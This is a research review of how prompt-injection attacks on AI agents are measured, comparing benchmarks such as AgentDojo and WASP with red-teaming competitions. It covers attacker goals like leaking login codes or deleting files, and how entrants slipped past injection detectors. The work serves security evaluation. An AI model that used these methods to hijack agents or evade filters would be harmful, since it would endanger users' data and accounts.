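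AgentDojo's goals also range from one step to twenty, whereas an Arena entrant typically needed one tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on 2024 models rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as sending out a security code. This supports the idea that AgentDojo's goals are harder for the attacker, though the result is old and comes from a fixed attack. Newer suites are becoming more like the competitions. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as including helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do its job by ignoring every instruction it finds.

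A longer task gives the attacker more chances to fail, and Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *WASP*. Their benchmark tests agents that use websites, on working copies of Reddit, a discussion site, and GitLab, where programmers share code. They thought earlier tests often gave the attacker too much access. For example, someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can already collect every customer's card number without hijacking an agent. In WASP, the attacker can only do what an ordinary user can, such as write a post or open an issue (a public report about a software project).

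The user's tasks are simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The 21 attacker goals are far more serious and include deleting the user's project, making the attacker its owner and changing the user's email address. Combining each goal with two attack templates and two user tasks gives 84 cases. Evtimov and colleagues score each case twice. A language model reads the agent's actions and decides whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal.

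| Model | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% |

The models ran in different software, so the rows aren't a fair ranking, but the columns show how the definition of failure changes the result. A tester would report that o1 failed in most cases if any diversion counted, but in fewer than half if only completed goals counted.

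Evtimov and colleagues tracked what GPT-4o did after reading an injection. In nearly half the cases, its first action served the attacker, but it then often went back to the user's task or clicked on something irrelevant. They call this "security through incompetence" and expect it to fade as agents improve. Their results fit this expectation, since o1 was the best of the tested agents at ordinary web tasks and also completed the most attacks. These models are now old, so a current agent that follows an injection is probably much more likely to complete the attack.

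WASP also directly tests how much it helps an attacker to know the user's task. Its standard templates mention that task and claim that the attacker's action is a necessary part of it. Evtimov and colleagues removed that detail and repeated the test on two agents whose standing instructions included a warning about injections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted in 32% of cases, down from 50%, and GPT-4o in 7%, down from 23%. Completed attacks were too rare to compare, with three versus none for Claude and one in each condition for GPT-4o.

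Knowing the user's task made a real difference here, while in AgentDojo, knowing the user's and the model's names added only about two percentage points to the template's success against GPT-4o. The task probably helps more because it gives the attacker a pretext, which a name doesn't. Arena entrants knew the task and much else, so their extra information could well have raised their success rate by a similar factor.

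### Faults in the static tasks

Some of WASP's low figures may come from two design faults that make agents look safer than they are. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can post the comment the user wants without reading the issue description that contains the attack. The default title of the attacker's issue is also conspicuous and unrelated to the rest of the text. For a stronger test, the paper uses a task in which the agent must read the description to decide which of two comments to post, and it replaces the titles with ones that fit.

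Other faults make agents look more vulnerable than they are. The clearest example in *Indirect Prompt Injections* is Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 tests in which the agent splits a request into two parts and picks tools for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as a success when that tool runs. The success rate against GPT-4o was roughly 70%. It fell to 9.25% when the researchers let the agent pick its own tools from a list that still included the attacker's, so most of the original successes occurred because the benchmark added the tool itself.

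No competition entrant has that much power over an agent. A reader who compared the 70% with the Arena's rates would conclude that the static test was much harsher.

InjecAgent, an older benchmark, skips most of the agent's work and gives the model a ready-made tool result. Each attack has a basic and an "enhanced" version. The enhanced versions succeeded less often against GPT-4o (3.8% compared with 8.3%), probably because they look so obviously malicious. InjecAgent also doesn't measure whether the agent can still do useful work.

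The faults in AgentDojo matter less for the gap because they concern the user's task and don't explain why so few attacks succeed. In one Slack task, for example, the user wants a summary of an article sent to a colleague. An agent that sends the right summary and one other message fails, because the scoring program checks that the colleague's inbox has exactly one new message. Correcting this and similar faults, along with attack texts that overwrote data the agent needed, raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

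The researchers blame the attack texts for that. They built a defence in which a language model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions, and the attack that comes with AgentDojo never succeeded against it. On the same Slack tasks, a mix of more deceptive templates and adaptive attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

### A competition that gave attackers less information

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft competition that withheld some of what the Arena gave attackers. Teams attacked an email assistant in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. They submitted an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message with specified contents to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a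 profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

Entrants never saw the assistant's reply. The organisers also withheld its system prompt and the exact name of the email tool, adding random characters to the name so that entrants couldn't guess it. The attacker's goal was further from the user's request than most goals in the Arena, because a user who asks for a summary doesn't expect the assistant to send an email.

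In other ways, the organisers made attacks easier. They disclosed how the assistant selected emails and how each defence worked, and they didn't penalise failed attempts. They also gave entrants feedback that a real attacker would rarely get. After each submission, entrants learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the tool with the right address and contents.

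The defences included classifiers that look for injections, a language model acting as a judge, and a method that watches for changes in the model's internal activity. Here is how submissions fared in the first phase:

| Stage reached | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| The assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 |
| No defence flagged it | 180,000 |
| The assistant called the email tool | 7,200 |
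| The address was right | 6,100 |
| The contents were right too | 3,000 |

That is a success rate of 0.8%. In another 21,400 submissions, the assistant produced exactly the message the attacker wanted, but a defence had flagged the email. Without detectors, as in the Arena, about 6.6% of the same emails would have succeeded. The rate without detectors might have been higher, because entrants toned down their texts to avoid detection. The assistant called the tool for about 19% of the flagged emails and 4% of the others.

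Detectors cut the success rate to about an eighth, a larger effect than the difference between the Arena's tool and coding scenarios. Running models without safeguards may have been the most important way the Arena favoured attackers, at least for predicting how a deployed product would do.

Comparing the 0.8% with the Arena's overall 3.2% does not isolate the effect of information, because the two competitions also differed in other ways. The LLMail-Inject assistant ran on Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than most of the Arena's models, and the LLMail-Inject entrants all pursued nearly the same goal.

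Determined teams still got through when they had less information. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually got past the text classifier, and 17% got past all the defences at once. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No team then got past all the defences at once on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say which of them stopped the attacks.

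Level 1 put only two emails in front of the assistant and was meant to be the easiest, but teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had the least success there. Designers evidently can't assume that a situation that looks easy for the attacker will be easy.

### How much of the gap this explains

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a test's set-up can change its result even when the attack text stays the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, they ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models and varied only where they put one fixed attack text. They put it either in the result that a tool returned, as in an ordinary indirect injection, or in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does.

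Gemini 3 Flash followed the attack 8.8% of the time when it was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other.

For those two models, moving the text without rewording it made about as much difference as the adaptive searches made for some defences in Nasr and colleagues' work. But which location was more vulnerable depended on the model. On average across all 13 models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time in the tool result and 31.5% in the tool description. Only a few models had a serious weakness that testing the tool result alone would miss, and for the median model, testing both places raised the measured risk by 1.4 percentage points. Changing a tool's description also requires control of the tool,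 which Arena entrants didn't have. Sakib and colleagues therefore show how large such effects can be, but their findings don't explain the Arena's results.

On balance, the choice of situation probably raises competition scores. The Arena's entrants knew the user's task, pursued goals close to it and faced no filters. Results from WASP and LLMail-Inject suggest that knowing the task and facing no filters can each change a success rate severalfold. The concealment rule offset part of the entrants' advantage. Faults in benchmarks can also make static scores too high as easily as too low.

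Differences in tasks and rules matter most when comparing per-attempt success rates from two tests. They could account for the entire gap between 1% in one test and 5% in another, but it is much harder for them to explain a gap between almost no successful attacks and a success in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues found that larger gap on AgentDojo's own tasks, where the template and the entrants had the same harmful goals.

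A cleaner test would run a standard template in the Arena's scenarios, against the same models and with the same checks. If the template also did well there, easy situations would explain much of the entrants' success. Dziemian and colleagues have published the scenarios and the scoring code, so other researchers could run this test.

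## The view that the two scores count different things

Suppose every attack on an agent has a 1% chance of working. A benchmark that tries each scenario once will show a success rate of about 1%. A competition with 500 attempts per scenario will find at least one success in nearly every scenario, because the chance of 500 failures in a row is below 1%. The agent, the tasks and the quality of the attacks are the same in both tests.

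On this view, much of the published gap exists because the two scores count different things. Inventive entrants and different scenarios may also contribute, but nobody can tell how much until both tests use the same kind of score.

### One competition, three success rates

The clearest example is the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names and released new scenarios each week. Every scenario gave the agent a job, simulated tools and some rules, and the entrant had to make the agent break a particular rule. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and Gray Swan's own summary give these examples:

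- A medical clerk agent may look up only the current user's record, and the entrant wants another patient's.
- A pharmacy sales agent must respect a legal limit of $35 for a vial of insulin, and the entrant wants it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more.
- A user asks an agent to analyse log files, and a planted log entry tells the agent to open every file on the system to every user.

The log file attack is indirect, while the other two take place in the chat. A chat attack could run over several turns, so one attempt was sometimes a whole conversation. Automated judges ruled on the results, and the Institute's staff decided appeals.

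Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. Those same events produce three very different success rates:

| Success rate | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.46% | successful attempts (62,137) | all attempts (1,797,957) |
| 12.7% | successful interactions | user sessions |
| 100% | scenarios that broke at least once | the 44 scenarios, for each model |

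The 3.46% comes from adding up the per-model results that Gray Swan (2025) published after the event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the 12.7% and defines its success rate per user session. If the 12.7% pools all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, with three or four attempts in each. The 100% means that every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The 3.46% and 100% figures both come from the same attacks on the same tasks, so none of the difference between them can be due to the attackers' skill or the choice of tasks.

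Measuring both by success per attempt can even reverse the usual gap. Entrants succeeded in 2.41% of their attempts on GPT-4o, while AgentDojo's standard template, sent once per pair, succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time. The reversal shows how much the reputation of competitions as the harsher test depends on counting any break, however many attempts it took. It doesn't show that the template was a better attack, because the tasks were different and the competition's total includes beginners' guesses and early experiments.

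The session rates also vary a lot with the type of attack:

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | none tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of direct and indirect attacks, and would have been about twice as high with only indirect ones. This is one reason not to conclude much from the similarity between the 3.46% here and the 3.2% in the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where every attack was indirect and the models were newer.

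Every model failed at least once in every scenario, although the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The number of attempts made this result almost inevitable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking faced 110,089 attempts, or about 2,500 per scenario, and failed about 37 times per scenario on average.

The top five entrants tied at 924 "unique breaks" each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break is a new pair of model and scenario, each of the five broke 924 of the 968 possible pairs. A single skilled attacker with a month to spare could apparently break almost every pair without a crowd's help, and that is a more realistic threat than 2,000 people working in parallel.

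### The chance of at least one success

The link between the per-attempt rate and coverage is simple if all attempts are alike. Say each succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.9% after 1,000.

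The formula can be tested against results for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from competition attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

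The formula also fails on the Arena results for the same model. The model faced roughly 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly over the 37 scored scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5%, the formula gives each scenario an 80% chance of being broken, so about 30 should have broken, but only 13 did.

### Why the formula gives too many breaks

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard. Imagine two scenarios, one that breaks on 9.4% of attempts and one that never breaks. The average success rate is 4.7%, but even after thousands of attempts only one of them will have broken. Easy scenarios break early, and further successes against them don't raise the share of scenarios broken. For a given average rate and the same number of attempts at each scenario, unequal difficulty can only lower that share.

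The Opus 4.5 benchmark scores fit this explanation. Under the formula, the 33.6% score at ten attempts implies a per-attempt rate of 4.0%, but the 63.0% score at 100 attempts implies only 1.0%. The implied rate falls because the easier scenarios are broken in the early attempts and the remaining ones are harder.

Effort was uneven in the Arena too. Dziemian and colleagues note that entrants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and that a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. If entrants gave up on a scenario after a few tries, it may have stayed unbroken only because it got so few attempts. Successes also came in clusters. One person supplied all 63 attacks based on the fake simulation template, and these differed only slightly. Someone who finds a text that works can produce many more successes without breaking a new scenario.

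A rough calculation suggests that difficulty varied a great deal between scenarios. If entrants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have made about 7,800 in the 24 scenarios where no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The average success rate in those scenarios would then be unlikely to exceed 0.04%, compared with about 1.4% in the 13 scenarios where at least one attack succeeded. Uneven effort could explain such a large difference only if entrants had mostly ignored the 24 scenarios.

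### Modelling unequal difficulty

Several researchers have tried to replace the single *p* with something more realistic. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content out of a chatbot, and the attacker was usually a program that makes random changes to a request. The same mathematics of repeated attempts applies to prompt injection, but the measured values may differ.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each task its own success rate. They assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average rate is α / (α + β). For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of tasks that have broken is approximately:

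1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here *C* is the constant Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α controls how quickly the unbroken share shrinks. When α is small, many tasks have rates close to zero, so the share shrinks slowly. With α at 0.5, an attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the unbroken share. If every task had a rate of 4.7%, the share would halve about every 14 attempts.

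The Opus 4.5 scores show the difference. Each calculated row below has an average single-attempt rate of 4.7%.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| All scenarios equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1 | 4.7% | 33% | 83% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.5 | 4.7% | 30% | 70% |
| 37% of scenarios never break, the rest break 7.5% of the time | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

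At 100 attempts, both Beta distributions come much closer to the score than the equal-difficulty formula does. No Beta distribution with this average matches the scores at both ten and 100 attempts, but the last row does. The 37% comes from the score at 100 attempts, so only the match at ten is evidence for that row, and three scores are too few to determine the shape of a distribution.

Scenarios that "never break" in this calculation may only be those where none of the saved attacks works. The published version of the benchmark has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 each. If Anthropic used a similar set, 100 attempts at a scenario would have used nearly all of its attacks, whereas a competition entrant could have written a new one.

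Feng and colleagues tested their model by using 100 attempts per task to estimate the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline method.

They also found that rankings can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Two models could swap places in the same way if one fails occasionally in every scenario and the other fails often in a few. The first may look better in a single-attempt benchmark and worse in a competition that allows many attempts, even if both tests are accurate.

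Researchers disagree about exactly how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. Earlier studies found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) ask why it falls so slowly, since the retry formula makes the same quantity fall exponentially for any single task. They confirmed the exponential fall on 159 harmful requests and on mathematics problems.

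They proved that a power law appears in the average when enough tasks have success rates close to zero. On each task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase, but the very hard tasks take so many attempts that they slow the average down. This also explains why the attacker's average success rate against one small Llama model rose faster than a power law allows. That model had no such group of hard requests, since the attacker broke every one within the budget.

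In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no clean power law. In tests on five open models, success rates looked log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard tasks than a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate, and an attacker who makes many attempts does better than a fixed power law would predict. Biroli fitted this model to at most 100 variations per request and used it to predict results for 10,000.

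Another group had reported that the curve changes from a power law to an exponential at large budgets. Biroli thinks this happens because the test sets are limited in size. Any finite set has a hardest task, and once the others have been broken, the curve depends only on that task's rate.

The disagreement matters mostly for extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000. Both sides accept that some tasks are harder than others. Biroli's model excludes attacks that improve through feedback, so it doesn't describe competition entrants who rewrite their texts after each response.

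### Sending a text again and writing a new one

An attacker can resend the same text and rely on the randomness in a model's responses, or write a new text to look for one that works better. Biroli's model counts these separately, as *N* different texts and *M* runs of each. If a text has a 5% chance of working on each run, 20 runs give it a 64% chance of working at least once. If it has no chance, only a different text can help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) that repeats count as separate attempts only if something varies between them.

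Simply repeating a request can often succeed against a weak model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without disguising them. They sampled 50 responses to each request, at an unusually random setting, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests reported 31% for a single try. It also tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. The best reached 88% on this model, and many others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who claims that a clever attack works should first check how well plain repetition does.

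In the Arena, search seems to have mattered more. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, so the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 were almost all different texts. They also reran a selection of successful attacks once each on the models they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If every text had the same 0.5% chance of breaking Opus 4.5, almost none of the attacks rerun on that model would have worked again.

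Most texts evidently had almost no chance against the resistant models, while a few worked about half the time or more. Finding one of those few was hard, but a few repeats were then usually enough, since a text that works half the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in four runs. The number of attempts is hard to separate from the quality of the attack, because each new attempt is also a chance to find a better text.

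However, entrants' success rates didn't clearly improve over the competition. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes per attempt should have risen if entrants had steadily learned how to beat a model, and fallen if they had run out of weaknesses to find.

For several models, though, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants reused a good template that one of them had found. Individual entrants could also have improved even though the overall rate was steady, because new scenarios in the second wave or a move to harder targets may have offset what they learned. The curve counts every successful attack, including repeats in the same scenario, so it doesn't show how quickly coverage grew.

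If breaks grow in proportion to attempts, the number of breaks is a poor measure of security. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 had the fewest breaks of any model, at 349, compared with 1,613 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. But o3 faced only 13,958 attempts, and attacks on it succeeded more often, at a rate of 2.50% compared with 1.47% for Claude.

### When two success rates can be compared

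Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To say which probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed. Two success rates can then support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is better, if they meet two conditions:

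- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities are ones that it makes sense to compare.
- **Measurement validity:** each success rate is a sound measurement of its own probability.

They explain the first condition with a medical example. If more patients are alive after two years on a new treatment than after three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the comparison.

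Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in published work on jailbreaks. In one study, an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and the gradient attack GCG scored 31%. The testers had sampled 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation and kept the best, but only one for GCG. By the retry formula, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time with 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, using the texts it produces along the way.

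Comparing AgentDojo's single-attempt score with a competition's coverage fails the first condition for the same reason. Matching the number of attempts may not be enough. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the Arena and 4.7% in the benchmark, but the benchmark replays attacks that had already worked on some model, while the Arena figure also includes attacks that never worked.

On the second condition, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at what the tests count as harmful. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They also looked at errors by the judge, the program or person that decides whether an attack worked. If *a* is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average:

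(share of real successes the judge accepts) × *a* + (share of failures the judge wrongly accepts) × (1 − *a*)

In one example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

These errors matter more when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on a model succeed, and a judge accepts all of them but also 1% of the failures. The measured rate would be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Coverage is even more sensitive to these errors. If a judge wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, then 1,000 failed attempts on a scenario have a 63% chance of producing at least one false break.

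Both Gray Swan competitions had some protection against this. In most Arena scenarios, a program checked for the exact tool call, which leaves less room for error than grading by a language model. Human reviewers heard appeals in the 2025 competition, but appeals mostly correct successful attacks that were marked as failures, since entrants have no reason to appeal an undeserved success.

### Unjudged attempts and late arrivals

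A competition's success rate also depends on which attempts are judged. In the Arena, entrants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The 3.2% overall rate counts the roughly 204,000 unsubmitted attempts as failures, although nobody judged them. Some may have worked, for instance when an entrant had already broken that scenario and saw no point in submitting again. Judging errors aside, the true per-attempt rate is therefore probably above 3.2%. It is also probably well below 12.8%, because people tend to submit attempts that look successful.

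The success rate in an older competition also depends heavily on what is counted. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports on an event in which entrants could try out attacks in a practice area before submitting them. Of 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7% succeeded, compared with 83.2% of 41,596 submissions. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges (90%) within a few days, and nobody ever solved the tenth.

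The other problem is that models sometimes join a competition late. Gray Swan added o3 and an unnamed model towards the end of the 2025 event, when entrants already had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. That rate was still the sixth-lowest of the 22 models, and correcting it would only make o3 look stronger. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena at the start of its second main wave, which raises the same concern. Comparing models only over the period when all of them were available would remove part of this problem.

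### Whether a break is a break

Someone responsible for an agent's security might object that the counting method doesn't matter. If an entrant got the agent to hand over a patient's record, the agent can do that, however the attempts are counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* similarly argues that even a low success rate is worrying, because one successful attack can compromise a whole system.

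This view is right about what a break proves, provided the break was judged correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof", and their criticism applies only when people turn the results into rates and compare them. A developer who wants to find and fix weaknesses can use a successful attack without knowing how many attempts came before it.

But the objection doesn't explain why a benchmark missed the weakness, and the difference in counting often can. GPT-5 Mini's 0% against the AgentDojo template came from one attempt at each of 80 pairs. If the true attack success rate were 3.7%, there would be a 5% chance of 80 failed attempts in a row. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries per pair would break about 98% of the pairs, if they were equally hard. A score of 0% in a small static test is therefore compatible with nearly every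 pair being broken in a competition, even if the entrants' attacks are no better than the template.

One break also doesn't show how much work an attacker needs. An agent that fails on one attempt in 15 and an agent that fails on one in 10,000 can both reach full coverage if enough people attack them. Anyone who sends a few dozen emails can break the first. Breaking the second takes either a much better text or far more messages, which give the operator more chances to notice the attack.

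Extra attempts help an attacker only if some injection has a chance of working. An injection that asks for an action outside the agent's plan will fail against CaMeL however often the attacker sends it.

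## What happens when the tasks are held fixed

If easier situations explained most of the gap, the gap should shrink when competition entrants' attacks and a benchmark's template are tried on the same tasks. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues makes it possible to check this because its entrants attacked task pairs from AgentDojo.

### A crowd on AgentDojo's tasks

The organisers set 40 challenges with $20,000 in prizes, using ten models and five defences. For each defence, they paired one user task with one injection task and ran the pair with and without the defence. They gave the models pseudonyms and didn't tell entrants that some systems had a defence.

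In 29 combinations of task pair, model and defence, the competition overlapped with the automated search. The counts for the search and the best individual are worked out from the published percentages:

| Attacker | Combinations broken, out of 29 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 0 | 0% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 20 | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | about 22 | 75% |
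| All entrants together | 29 | 100% |

Most of the gap remains when the tasks are identical. One program or one skilled person, rather than a crowd, was enough to raise the attack success rate from zero to about 70%.

The table is weaker evidence that people beat programs. The best individual broke about two more combinations than the search did. Only three people tried all 29 combinations, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues conclude that human red-teaming still usefully complements automated attacks. The crowd's 100% supports this, but that figure treats everyone who took part as a single attacker.

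The search ran only once on each combination. Nasr and colleagues say that its results vary a lot between runs and that several independent runs would probably improve its score considerably. A few hundred independent runs would be a fairer comparison with a crowd.

They also describe the entrants as more efficient per query, but this seems to depend on counting each person's queries separately. If 300 people send 50 queries each, the target receives 15,000, compared with at most 800 from the search. People also think between queries, and they spent more effort on some challenges than on others. But the search used the filters' confidence scores, while the entrants didn't know there was a filter.

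The 29 combinations weren't typical of AgentDojo either. On the wider set of 80 pairs, the template succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and the search usually succeeded more than 80% of the time. Both did worse on the 29 combinations. These also cover very few task pairs, because the organisers chose only one per defence. If they chose pairs on which the template was already failing, its 0% success rate overstates the gap.

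### Rates per submission

Appendix E of the same paper gives a much less alarming set of numbers, the share of submissions that succeeded on each challenge. There were six models per defence:

| Defence | Suite | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Models that did worse with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | Workspace | 1.9–11.1% | 0.0–2.4% | 1 of 6 |
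| PromptGuard (filter) | Slack | 0.6–9.3% | 1.0–23.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | Workspace | 0.2–14.3% | 0.2–12.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | Slack | 0.2–28.8% | 0.4–43.7% | 4 of 6 |
| Protect AI (filter) | Travel | 0.0–12.8% | 0.0–32.5% | 4 of 6 |

Of the 60 rates behind this table, 46 are below 10%, so most of the systems resisted most individual submissions. A crowd making many attempts could still break every system, as the retry formula shows.

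In the last column, attacks succeeded more often against the defended system than against the undefended one in 17 of 30 comparisons. With PromptGuard, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks suspicious text has no obvious way to make an agent more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so the more likely explanation is that different people attacked the two systems in different ways. Entrants may have solved the undefended version and then pasted their text into the defended one. The prize for the shortest attack also encouraged people who had already succeeded to submit many shortened versions of the same text, and each one that worked raised the rate.

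These rates are therefore a poor guide to which defence works. Attack success fell for five of the six models with MELON, the only defence with which it fell for most of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

### The challenges that read 0.0%

Five of the 60 rates are 0.0%. One is for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking. The other four are for GPT-5 on the Travel task, at low and medium reasoning settings, with and without the Protect AI filter. Yet Nasr and colleagues write that entrants defeated every challenge in the study and succeeded on all 29 shared combinations.

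Rounding could reconcile the two, but a challenge with one success shows as 0.0% only if it drew more than 2,000 submissions. The paper reports 69 successful injections against MELON in total. The average success rate across the six models was about 1%, which suggests about 6,600 submissions, or 1,100 per model. A single challenge could have drawn more than 2,000, but that would be unusually many.

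A difference in scoring is more plausible. To score on the competition site, an entrant had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's. In the main text, Nasr and colleagues require only that the attacker's task be completed, as they did for the search. An attack that got the agent to send the attacker's email but left the user's request unfinished would count in the main text but not on the competition site. If the rates in the appendix follow the competition's rule, a challenge could show 0.0% there even though it was broken by the main text's rule.

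The 29 combinations may also leave out these five challenges. The 100% could then be correct, but the broader statement about every challenge would still be wrong. The paper doesn't settle this, so the 100% is best read as success on every one of 29 selected combinations, probably under the looser rule. It isn't evidence that people broke GPT-5 on the Travel task at any measurable rate.

### New attacks and repeated attacks in January 2025

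An older experiment changed fewer things at once. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most other models of the time. Staff had first fixed bugs in AgentDojo's tasks and removed some low-quality ones.

Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against this model using a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace suite, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

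This comparison is cleaner than the one with 29 combinations because tasks were held back. The red-teamers couldn't keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the task that counted, and a break after hundreds of tries didn't count towards their score. The suite and the model were the same on both sides, so nearly all of the 70-point rise must come from the new attacks. Choosing the strongest of several attacks after the test favours a lucky one, but that luck couldn't produce a difference this large.

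The new attacks were tailored only to the model, but they also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, which they hadn't been written for. Competition entrants and the automated search usually tailor a text to a single scenario. This result suggests that detailed knowledge of the task is sometimes helpful but not necessary.

CAISI's experiment with repetition used five injection tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
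- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom note

Across these tasks, average success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

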